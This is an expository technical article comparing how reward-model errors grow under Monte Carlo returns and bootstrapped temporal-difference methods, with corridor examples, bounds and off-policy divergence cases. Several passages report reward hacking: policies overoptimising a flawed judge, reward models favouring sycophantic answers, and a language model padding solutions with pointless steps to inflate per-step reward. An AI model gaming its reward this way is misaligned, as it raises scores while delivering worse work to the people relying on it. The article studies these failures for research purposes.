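# How reward-model errors grow in bootstrapped value methods and in Monte Carlo returns

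## Reward models, returns and bootstrapped value estimates

Reinforcement learning trains software to make sequences of decisions using numerical feedback, called the reward. In chess, the reward comes from the rules, which determine who won. Nobody can write a comparable rule for a good answer to a medical question, so developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people would prefer, then train an AI assistant to score well with it. A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour in place of the true objective. Some of its scores are wrong, and the assistant learns from those too.

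The harm a reward model's errors do depends partly on how the training algorithm estimates long-run value from individual rewards. It can add up all the rewards that followed a decision (*Monte Carlo estimation*), or it can add the next reward to its current estimate of the rewards after that (*bootstrapping*). Bootstrapping has a reputation for making a reward model's errors worse.

### Values, returns and three targets

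Murphy (2025) explains the basic terms in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, using a corridor of three cells (top, middle and bottom) with an exit beyond each end. At each step the agent, the program being trained, moves up or down. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving by the lower exit and nothing for any other move. The agent's current cell is the *state*, its move is the *action*, and the rule that picks a move in each cell is the *policy*.

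The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ for each step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, an agent that always moves down gets a return of 1 from the bottom cell, 0.9 from the middle and 0.81 from the top. A detour would not lower the return if γ were 1, and only the move straight into the exit would have a nonzero return if γ were 0.

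The *value* of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state under a given policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's average at that state. If the policy always moves down, for example, moving up once from the middle cell delays the exit by two steps. The action value is then 0.9³ = 0.729 and the state value is 0.9, so the advantage is −0.171.

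A learning algorithm has to estimate these values from episodes. The detour is one such episode. It goes from the middle cell to the top, back to the middle, to the bottom and then to the exit, and its four steps have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Suppose the algorithm's current estimates are 0.5 for the top cell, 0.6 for the middle and 0.8 for the bottom. To update its estimate for the starting cell, it needs a *target*, a number to move that estimate towards.

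The Monte Carlo target is the complete return, 0.729. It uses none of the current estimates.

The one-step *temporal-difference* (TD) target is the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

This is bootstrapping: the algorithm updates one estimate towards another. It can also wait two or three steps before filling in an estimate, which in this episode gives 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.486 and 0.729 × 0.8 = 0.583. The *λ-return* averages all of these, with weights set by a number λ between 0 and 1. For this four-step episode (a longer one only adds terms in the same pattern), with $G^{(n)}$ as the target that uses n real rewards and $G$ as the complete return,

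$$G^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\left(G^{(1)} + \lambda G^{(2)} + \lambda^2 G^{(3)}\right) + \lambda^3 G$$

The weighted average equals the one-step target at λ = 0 and the Monte Carlo return at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, the weights on the four numbers are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the weighted average is 0.511.

The algorithm then moves its estimate part of the way, by a learning rate η: V(s) becomes V(s) + η × (target − V(s)). With η = 0.1:

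| Target | Number | Estimate for the middle cell, from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (λ = 1) | 0.729 | rises to 0.613 |
| λ-return (λ = 0.5) | 0.511 | falls to 0.591 |
| One-step TD (λ = 0) | 0.450 | falls to 0.585 |

The same episode therefore moves the estimate in opposite directions under the two methods, because the one-step target includes any error in the 0.5. Bootstrapping is still useful because a complete return accumulates the randomness of many rewards and moves, so it varies widely between episodes, and the algorithm has to wait for the episode to end. Murphy describes the tradeoff as lower variance but more bias in the bootstrapped target.

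Many algorithms train a policy and a value function together. The value function then goes by the name of *critic*, and its job is to supply advantages: the algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A standard recipe, generalised advantage estimation, uses the same λ:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

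At λ = 1 the later estimates cancel, which leaves the Monte Carlo return minus V(s_t). The critic is then only a *baseline* subtracted from the return. In the corridor, moving up from the middle gets 0.729 − 0.6 = 0.129 and moving down gets 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Both are 0.3 too high because the critic undervalues the middle cell by 0.3, but the gap between them is still correct at 0.171. At λ = 0 the two moves get −0.15 and 0.12. Those numbers also depend on the critic's estimates for the top and bottom cells, where its errors differ, so the gap is 0.27 instead of 0.171.

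### How a reward model learns, and how it errs

In language-model training, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is one response. The reward model usually scores the finished response, so, much as in the corridor, the only reward comes at the end of many steps.

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which is better. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring response y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference in their scores:

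$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the fit unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the score.

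*Reward error* is the reward model's score minus the true reward. It is *random* if it averages to zero and *systematic* if it persists on the same inputs. Disagreement among human annotators is one source of random error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. The researchers flipped a quarter of their training labels to imitate this disagreement. Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of this noise.

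More comparisons don't correct a bias that raters share. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that if raters favour answers that agree with the user, a reward model that perfectly fits unlimited preference data will favour them too. To see how common this bias is, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

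The most familiar case is length. Reward models often give long responses high scores however helpful they are, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats the number of paragraphs as a similar bias. Thorough answers are often longer, so length carries some information about quality, which makes the bias hard to remove. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, however large the sample, so the data can't always separate a good quality from a feature that usually accompanies it. When they trained a small language model with a penalty on length, its responses got shorter as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, as the optimisation moved to another flaw in the same reward model.

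Reward models also fail on inputs unlike their training data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, found that unfamiliar prompts often led to instability or collapse, and restricted training to prompts from the reward model's own dataset. Larger reward models handled unfamiliar responses better.

The distinction between random and systematic error is less clear in practice than in theory. A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so an error that began as a careless label persists on that response. It is random only in the sense that it may average out over many different responses. Error is strictly random only if the judge's score for the same response varies between evaluations, as it can when a language model samples its verdicts.

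Some systematic errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every output still ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does, and that what matters is how the error relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. This is right when each whole response gets a single score. When there is a reward at every step, adding a positive constant rewards the agent for taking longer. If a reward model added 0.2 to every move in the corridor, an agent that shuttled between cells forever would collect 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, while one that left by the lower exit from the bottom cell would get 1.2.

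### Overoptimisation

Training against a flawed reward model usually helps at first. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the original systematic study. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a recent case in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a cheap language model as judge, and had a stronger judge grade the same policy every 20 steps. The cheap judge's score on the test questions climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Uniform generosity in the cheap judge can't explain this divergence, because it would have raised the scores by the same amount throughout training.

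On the size of the problem, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is how far the policy may drift from its starting point (its KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the ceiling by only about 40%, and drift beyond what the data support risks overoptimisation. Overoptimisation isn't inevitable, though. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) the average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps of training. That is a short run: at step 100 the stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment was still reporting improvement.

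Yang and colleagues found overoptimisation when training with GRPO, which has no critic and doesn't bootstrap. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without bootstrapping, and finding it in a run with a critic isn't evidence that the critic caused it.

### Which algorithms bootstrap, and on whose data

Experience is *on-policy* if the policy being evaluated or improved collected it, and *off-policy* if another policy did, such as an older version of the same agent, a person, or a system with saved logs. This distinction, together with whether a method bootstraps, separates the main algorithms fairly well.

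REINFORCE makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the complete return that followed it, usually after subtracting a baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) updates the policy in small steps and normally has a critic. Q-learning learns action values, and its target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the next reward plus the highest estimated value among the next actions, discounted by $\gamma$. Offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed dataset without collecting new experience, and many of its methods are based on Q-learning.

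| Method | Does it bootstrap? | Whose data does it use? |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | No | The current policy's |
| GRPO | No | The policy's own, from just before the update |
| PPO | Yes if λ is below 1; at λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline in the advantage | The policy's own, from just before the update |
| Q-learning | Yes, with a maximum over actions | Anyone's |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Usually | Other policies', from a fixed dataset |

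Bootstrapping and off-policy data are often used together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a problem. Switching from GRPO to Q-learning, for example, adds bootstrapping, off-policy data and a maximum over actions, and each can cause its own problems. Combining bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation (storing values in shared parameters, such as a neural network's) can make estimates diverge. This combination is known as the *deadly triad*. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates gives a value that is too high on average, which is called *overestimation bias*.

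### The claim, and three things it can mean

Bista (2026), a textbook titled *Reinforcement Learning*, has a section called "Errors can bootstrap into future errors", which is a fair statement of the common view. In the corridor, suppose the reward model wrongly assigns a reward of 0.2 to the step from the middle cell to the bottom one. The Monte Carlo return from the start of the detour rises at once by 0.9² × 0.2 = 0.162. Under one-step TD, the error first enters the estimate for the middle cell, then the estimate for the top cell, and then those for the states that lead to them. One might suspect that the error builds up along the way. Murphy, writing about why bootstrapped estimates sometimes diverge, describes a potential "self-reinforcing loop" in which an algorithm updates toward targets made from its own estimates.

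But "worse" can mean a larger error in estimated value, which is the gap between the critic's estimate for a state and that state's value under the true reward. It can also mean a final policy that earns less true reward after training. The size of the value error doesn't determine how good the policy is. If the critic overestimates every action at a state by ten points, the agent still picks the right one, but if two actions are nearly tied, an error of 0.01 can make it pick the wrong one.

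It can also mean unstable training, where the estimates swing or grow without limit, or the run collapses. A bad reward model can cause this, as *Nemotron-Cascade* reports, but so can the algorithm alone. In a classic counterexample that Murphy reproduces, one-step TD on off-policy data sends the parameters to infinity even though every reward is correctly zero. Training can also look smooth while the policy gets worse. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the training judge's score kept rising long after the answers had begun to get worse.

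## Theory of exact values: both methods inherit the same reward error

With a fixed policy and a table that holds a separate value for every state, bootstrapping doesn't make a reward error any worse. Suppose again that an agent in the corridor always moves down and receives the same false reward of 0.2 for the step from the middle cell to the bottom one. A complete return from the top cell is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.99, against a true value of 0.81. With one-step TD, the bottom cell settles at 1, the middle at 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, and the top at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. Both methods overestimate the top cell's value by 0.18 because they discount the false reward by one step, as they would any reward.

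### The general result

Let P be the transition matrix, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the policy takes the agent from s to s′, and let r be the list of average rewards, one per state. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, write the values of all states at once as

$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P^t r = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r$$

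where I is the identity matrix. The formula is linear in r. If a reward model supplies r + e in place of r, the values therefore change by

$$\hat V - V = (I-\gamma P)^{-1} e = e + \gamma P e + \gamma^2 P^2 e + \dots$$

The error in a state's value is the discounted sum of the reward errors that the policy will run into from there.

Monte Carlo estimation converges to this wrong value because it averages returns computed from the wrong rewards. TD's expected update is zero when V = r + e + γPV, and the only solution of that equation is (I − γP)⁻¹(r + e), the same wrong value. Murphy gives the standard result that tabular TD converges to this solution under conditions such as visiting every state repeatedly. Settings of λ between 0 and 1 give the same result. So does any distribution of visits that covers all the states, because changing one table entry doesn't change the others.

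*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the exact worst-case value error when an agent's model of both rewards and transitions is wrong. If only the rewards are wrong, by at most ε per step, the bound reduces to ε/(1 − γ). A constant reward error of ε reaches this bound. For example, with an error of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, every value is off by 0.1/0.01 = 10 under both TD and Monte Carlo.

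Reward errors of the same size can produce much smaller value errors if they cancel. Suppose the agent alternates between two states, one scored 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low. The value errors are then only about 0.05 in each direction. If the reward model scores only a finished response and γ = 1, as is common for language models, errors don't accumulate over steps, and the value error at any point in the text is the average reward error of the responses that might follow.

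Lobel and Parr also show that following the best policy for the wrong rewards loses at most twice the worst value error, or 2ε/(1 − γ), compared with the truly best policy. The loss may well be zero. For example, in a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, a constant reward error of 0.1 adds 10 to every value and changes no decision.

### Constant offsets when episodes vary in length

That last example depends on the task never ending. If every step has the same error c, the formula gives a value error of c times the expected number of steps remaining, with later steps discounted. A positive c therefore favours actions that prolong the episode, as the 0.2 added to every move in the corridor did, and a negative c favours actions that end it sooner.

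Preference data often leave c undetermined. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study reward models trained on pairs of short behaviour segments of equal length in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). A constant added to every step cancels out of these comparisons, as it did with whole responses.

Knox and colleagues mainly argue that these models don't learn a reward. The usual training method assumes that people prefer the segment with more reward. Knox and colleagues think people instead judge how much worse each action was than the best one available. If so, the learned function approximates the *optimal advantage*, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the rest.

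Using an exact optimal advantage as a reward would be harmless. The best return from any state would be zero, so picking the highest immediate reward would be optimal for any discount factor. But a learned approximation won't have a maximum of exactly zero in every state. If some loop (a path that returns to its starting state) has a positive total reward, then without discounting the agent does best by repeating it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent does best by ending the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

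Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared two agents: one took the action with the highest learned score in each state, and the other treated the scores as rewards and maximised their sum. The agents performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. In the other two runs, both agents were close to optimal.

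Their partial remedy is to include stretches that run past the end of an episode, with zero reward for every step after it, which gives the scores a fixed reference point. This moved the best score in each state closer to zero but not all the way, and they warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remains. Switching from TD to Monte Carlo wouldn't remove this bias, because it is in the rewards that both methods add up.

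The same problem occurs when language models get a reward for each step of their reasoning. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward model that scored every step between 0 and 1. The language model learned to pad its solutions with pointless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One padded solution had a return of 146.42, although a step reading "nothing" scored only 0.13. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which has a critic, but that return is a plain sum of rewards, so a Monte Carlo method would have reinforced the same padding.

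One of their fixes subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps can't increase the total reward. Training can also be biased towards too few steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a baseline that penalised responses with more steps led the model to write its whole answer as one very long step.

### Shorter horizons look like a benefit of Monte Carlo

Comparisons of the two methods can also differ in how far ahead each agent looks. Suppose a Monte Carlo agent sums only the next 32 rewards, undiscounted, as the one in *TD or not TD* (2018) did. A constant error of 0.1 in each reward adds 3.2 to its values. The same error adds 10 to the values of a TD agent with γ = 0.99 and no cut-off, so Monte Carlo appears about three times as robust.

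TD can stop after 32 steps as well. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, keep a separate value function for each number of remaining steps. The estimate for 32 steps bootstraps from the estimate for 31, that one from the estimate for 30, and so on down to zero steps, where the value is exactly zero. Crossing the two choices shows which one matters:

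| Value error from a constant reward error of 0.1 | Monte Carlo | TD |
|---|---|---|
| 32 steps, no discounting | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| No cut-off, γ = 0.99 | 10 | 10 |

Even the benefit of the cut-off is smaller than it looks. If the true reward is 1 at every step, the true values are 32 and 100, and the estimate is 10% too high in both cases. A short horizon protects against reward errors that come later than the real rewards, but it does harm when the errors come earlier. For example, an agent in the top cell of the corridor that looks only two steps ahead still counts the false reward, worth 0.18, but misses the exit.

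### Old errors after the reward model changes

Developers sometimes retrain the reward model while the policy is still learning, and bootstrapping then has a drawback of its own. Suppose a constant error has raised every table entry by 10, and the new reward model is perfect. A *sweep* replaces every entry with its one-step target. The reward in that target is now correct, but the next state's estimate still contains the old error, weighted by γ. At γ = 0.99, 37% of the error is left after 100 sweeps, and getting it below 0.1 takes about 460. If each sweep moves entries only a tenth of the way to their targets, 90% of the error is left after 100 sweeps.

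A Monte Carlo return scored by the new reward model contains no old estimates. Updating each state on 100 fresh returns, at the same learning rate of 0.1, removes almost all of the old error.

In the worst case, an old error shrinks only by a factor of γ per sweep. In the corridor, with the agent always moving down, three sweeps remove an old error completely, because each episode lasts at most three steps. *Deflated Dynamics Value Iteration* (Lee, Rakhsha and colleagues, 2024) speeds up the slow cases by mathematically removing the slowest-fading patterns of error. One such pattern is an error that is equal in all states, which *Switching-Geometry Analysis of Deflated Q-Value Iteration* (2026) treats separately for the same reason. An equal error everywhere is also the kind least likely to change a decision, but it can still distort the choice between continuing and stopping, because ending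 the episode has a known value of zero.

The saved data can be out of date too, because each old step that an off-policy method reuses has a score from whichever reward model was current when the agent collected it. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method for teaching simulated robots from human preferences, rescores all past experience whenever the reward model changes, which made learning more stable and improved performance considerably. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested leaving out this step. The researchers started with poor-quality experience that they had labelled with zero reward, and performance on a simulated walking task was worse when they never updated those labels.

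Rescoring has become routine, and *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it with Q-learning. But rescoring corrects only the rewards, so the old value estimates still have to be updated through sweeps. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) instead chose policy-gradient methods, which learn from recent experience, because they cope better with a changing reward.

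### Random error, where TD often does better

If the errors are random and average to zero, e is zero in the formula and both methods eventually find the true values. They can need very different amounts of data. Suppose each reward has independent noise with variance σ². The noise in a complete return then has variance

$$\sigma^2 (1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

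which is about 50σ² at γ = 0.99. With σ = 0.1, a single return is typically off by about 0.7, and the average of 100 returns by about 0.07. A constant error of 0.1 would still be contributing its full 10.

TD can reduce the noise further by sharing data between trajectories (records of single episodes). Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, illustrate this with a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout. Suppose each version gets 1,000 visitors, 2% of them click through, and 5% of those buy. Monte Carlo estimates each version's value from its own sales, of which there is about one per version. TD multiplies the version's click rate, based on about 20 clicks, by the checkout's sale rate, based on all 2,000 people who reached it. This reduces the typical error from about 100% of the true value to about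 24%.

Cheikhi and Russo prove that, with enough data, the ratio of the two methods' mean squared errors at a state s approaches a number C(s), the *inverse trajectory pooling coefficient*:

$$\frac{\text{TD error}}{\text{MC error}} \to C(s) = \sum_{s'} \mu_s(s')\,\frac{\text{expected visits to } s' \text{ after passing } s}{\text{expected visits to } s'}$$

The weights μₛ are largest for states that the agent often reaches from s and where the next step is noisy. C(s) is small when most visits to those states come from trajectories that did not pass through s. In the shop example, it is about 0.06. C(s) is never above 1, so with a tabular value function and plenty of data, TD is at least as accurate as Monte Carlo.

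In a simulated process with 120 steps and five states at each step, TD's squared error was about five times smaller than Monte Carlo's. Policy training depends on differences in value between states, and for the difference between two starting states, TD's squared error was up to 100 times smaller. Once two trajectories reach a common state, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels when one value is subtracted from the other.

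The theorem assumes that the data cover every state well. Mou and Qian (2024), in *Temporal difference learning adapts to incomplete coverage*, show that even without this assumption, TD's error is no worse than Monte Carlo's if the state of interest appears in the data often enough, apart from a term that shrinks faster as data accumulate. On a random network of 100,000 states, TD already had a lower error than Monte Carlo when most of the states hadn't appeared in the data, and its squared error eventually fell to about a sixth of Monte Carlo's. TD's full advantage can take longer to appear, because it may depend on states that the agent has hardly seen.

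None of this reduces systematic error. If the reward model overrates every sale by 20%, TD overrates every web page by 20% and reaches those wrong values sooner. When values are stored in a table, all of a frozen reward model's errors are systematic. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) reduced the noise in TD's targets by replacing each noisy reward with the average reward seen at that state. Fitting a reward model to noisy human judgements does much the same thing in advance, which reduces the noise but makes whatever error remains constant.

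The pooling can also disappear entirely. Cheikhi and Russo point out that if each state records the whole history (not just "checkout" but "checkout, reached from version 37"), no two trajectories share a state and TD gives the same estimates as Monte Carlo. This is normal in language-model training, where the state includes all the text so far, so tabular TD would gain nothing over Monte Carlo there. A language model's critic can share information between responses only by treating different texts as similar, which requires function approximation.

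## Theory of approximate values: when off-policy data enlarge a reward error

A critic with function approximation shares its parameters between states, so correcting its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. In the simplest case, the approximation is linear. Each state s has a list of numbers φ(s), called its *features*, and its estimated value is the weighted sum φ(s)ᵀw, where w is the list of learned weights. Most of the exact theory covers the linear case, but it is also relevant to neural networks because their last layer is usually linear.

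TD and Monte Carlo have the same worst-case bound on the harm from a reward error when the data are on-policy, but TD can multiply the error by any factor when the data are off-policy.

### On-policy data

A limited set of features usually can't represent the true value function V exactly. Let ΠV be the closest function that they can represent, judged by squared error averaged over the states that the policy visits. Monte Carlo estimation converges to ΠV. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that on-policy TD also converges for every λ, to an estimate V̂ that satisfies

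$$\|\hat V - V\| \le \frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|\Pi V - V\|$$

where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size over visited states. Amortila and colleagues cite a sharper factor for one-step TD, (1 − γ²)^(−1/2), and the same argument gives sharper factors for other values of λ. At γ = 0.99:

| λ | Original factor | Sharper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.95 | 5.95 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

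The 100 multiplies ‖ΠV − V‖, the size of the part of the value function that the features can't represent. It is not the factor by which bootstrapping magnifies a reward model's errors. If the features can represent V exactly, the whole term is zero for every λ.

The reward error adds a term of its own. TD's final estimate is linear in the rewards, so training on r + e gives the estimate for r plus the estimate that TD would reach if e were the only reward. On-policy, the size of that second estimate is at most

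$$\frac{\|e\|}{1-\gamma}$$

for TD, for Monte Carlo and for every λ in between. The reason is that on-policy data have the same mix of states before and after a step. Averaging an error over next states therefore can't increase its root-mean-square size, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Fitting the result with the features can't increase it either. The errors from successive steps then add up to at most ‖e‖(1 + γ + γ² + …), the same limit as for the exact values (I − γP)⁻¹e.

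An equal bound doesn't mean an equal error. *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* (Bertsekas, 1995) describes an agent that starts in state 50 and moves down one state at a time until the episode ends at 0. Rewards are not discounted, and the value of state i is estimated as i × w, where w is a single weight. In one case, the first move has a reward of −49 and every other move has a reward of 1. A reward model could produce those numbers if the true reward were always 1 and the model were wrong only about the first move. The true values would then be 50, 49, 48 and so on, which w = 1 fits perfectly.

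Trained on the wrong rewards, Monte Carlo learns w = 0.94 and one-step TD learns w = −0.96. TD therefore estimates the value of state 49 as −47 when its true value is 49, even though the agent receives the false reward before reaching that state.

TD isn't always the more sensitive of the two. The table gives the change in w from a single false reward of e:

| Where the false reward occurs | Monte Carlo | One-step TD |
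|---|---|---|
| First move, from state 50 | 0.0012e | 0.039e |
| Last move, from state 1 | 0.030e | 0.0008e |

Monte Carlo counts the last reward in the returns of all 50 states, but the first reward only in the return of state 50. One-step TD counts each reward once, weighted by the feature of the state where it occurs, which is 50 for the first move and 1 for the last. So TD is about 34 times as sensitive to an error on the first move and about 38 times less sensitive to an error on the last. That low sensitivity is little advantage, because a true reward on the last move gets the same small weight. In Bertsekas's other case, the only true reward is 1 on the last move, which makes every state worth 1, but TD's estimates never rise above 0.04.

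Tsitsiklis and Van Roy thought their bound strongly suggested that a higher λ gives more accurate estimates, but they also noted many reports that learning is faster with λ below 1. Bertsekas mentions one such report, in which Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program played better when trained with a small λ.

### A two-state example with off-policy data

Suppose state 1 leads to state 2 and the episode then ends. Their features are 1 and 2, so a weight of w gives value estimates of w and 2w. The true reward is always 0, so the correct weight is 0, but the reward model gives e for the step out of state 1.

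If the data contain only steps from state 1, the TD target is e + γ × 2w. Learning stops when the estimate equals its target:

$$w = e + 2\gamma w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{e}{1-2\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.45 this is 10e, and at γ = 0.49 it is 50e. The complete return from state 1 is e, so Monte Carlo learns w = e.

The error grows because raising w by 1 raises the next state's estimate by 2, and so raises the target by 2γ. If each update moves w all the way to its target, then at γ = 0.45 the weight goes from 0 to e, then 1.9e, then 2.71e, and approaches 10e. The agent never returns to state 1, but the error re-enters that state's estimate through the shared weight. With a separate table entry for each state, the estimate for state 1 would stop at e plus the discounted entry for state 2.

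Above γ = 0.5, each round adds more than the last. At γ = 0.6, the weight reaches about 187e after 20 full updates and keeps growing. A smaller learning rate slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Even without a reward error (e = 0), any nonzero starting weight grows in the same way.

State 2 would supply the missing correction. Its return is 0, so every step from state 2 pulls 2w back towards 0. On-policy data contain the two states equally often, and at γ = 0.45 TD then learns w = 0.24e and Monte Carlo 0.20e. At the more usual γ = 0.99, the outcome depends heavily on the mix of states:

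| Share of data from state 1 | One-step TD | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (on-policy) | 0.33e | 0.20e |
| 75% | 2.8e | 0.43e |
| 80% | 50e | 0.50e |
| 81% | Diverges | 0.52e |

A modest shift in the data, from 75% to 80%, makes TD's error 18 times larger. Nothing in the reward model has changed.

The problem shrinks quickly as λ rises and TD bootstraps less. With data from state 1 only, the general solution is w = e / (1 − 2γ(1 − λ)). At γ = 0.99, TD diverges for any λ below about 0.495. The learned w is 100e at λ = 0.5, but only 1.25e at λ = 0.9 and 1.11e at λ = 0.95.

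### The deadly triad

The two-state example contains all three parts of the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* give the usual summary of the triad, "Any two are OK, but not all three". In this example, removing any one part stops the runaway growth. A table has no shared weight, Monte Carlo targets contain no value estimates, and on-policy data include enough steps from state 2 to hold the weight down.

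The best-known demonstration is a counterexample that Leemon Baird published in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the original version, in which five outer states all lead to a single inner state. A shared weight counts once in each outer state's estimate and twice in the inner state's. Increasing this weight therefore raises the outer states' targets more than their estimates, as in the two-state example. The policy would spend nearly all its time in the inner state, where updates would bring the weight back down. But Baird's training data covered all six states equally, so updates at five states raised the weight while updates at only one lowered it.

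Baird's features have more weights than there are states, so the correct values are easy to represent. Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*, calculated that TD's error on a version of Baird's problem eventually grows by about 12% per update, doubling roughly every six updates. Murphy says such divergence occurs because bootstrapping usually doesn't minimise any fixed objective.

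How far off-policy do the data have to be? Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report that for any mix of states other than the policy's own, there is some task and some set of linear features on which one-step TD diverges. The margin can be very small. Che and colleagues use a variant of the two-state example in which state 2 leads back to itself forever. An on-policy agent ends up spending all its time in state 2. They show that TD has no unique solution when the share of data from state 1 is

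$$\frac{4(1-\gamma)}{3-2\gamma}$$

which is only 3.9% at γ = 0.99. With a larger share than that, the weight diverges.

These are worst cases, and many off-policy problems cause no trouble. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that each part of the triad comes in degrees. Developers can use more real rewards before bootstrapping, use a larger network, or keep the training data closer to the current policy. The survey contrasts Baird's example with Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that succeeded with bootstrapping and a neural network while learning on-policy, from its own games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network on stored experience, has all three parts.

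The rule that any two parts are safe has an exception that matters for neural networks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove convergence only for linear features, and they describe an example in which on-policy TD diverges with a nonlinear approximator. They call the example somewhat contrived and leave open whether an ordinary neural network could fail in the same way.

### Solving for the values directly

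One obvious response to divergence is to skip the updates and solve for the weights at which they would stop. *Least-squares TD* (LSTD) does this. If D is a diagonal matrix with each state's share of the data, and Φ has one row of features per state, LSTD computes

$$w = A^{-1}b, \qquad A = \Phi^\top D (I - \gamma P)\Phi, \qquad b = \Phi^\top D r$$

LSTD gives a finite answer whenever A is invertible, but the answer can be bad. In the two-state example with data from state 1 only and γ = 0.6, TD diverges and LSTD returns −5e. At γ = 0.49, both return 50e.

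A reward error e changes w by A⁻¹ΦᵀDe, so its effect can be largest when A is nearly singular. Let σ be the smallest singular value of Σ^(−1/2) A Σ^(−1/2), where rescaling by Σ = ΦᵀDΦ removes the units of the features. The reward error then changes the value estimates by at most ‖e‖/σ, in root mean square over the data. On-policy, σ is at least 1 − γ, which gives the earlier bound, but off-policy it can be arbitrarily close to zero. In the two-state table, σ is 0.01 when 80% of the data come from state 1.

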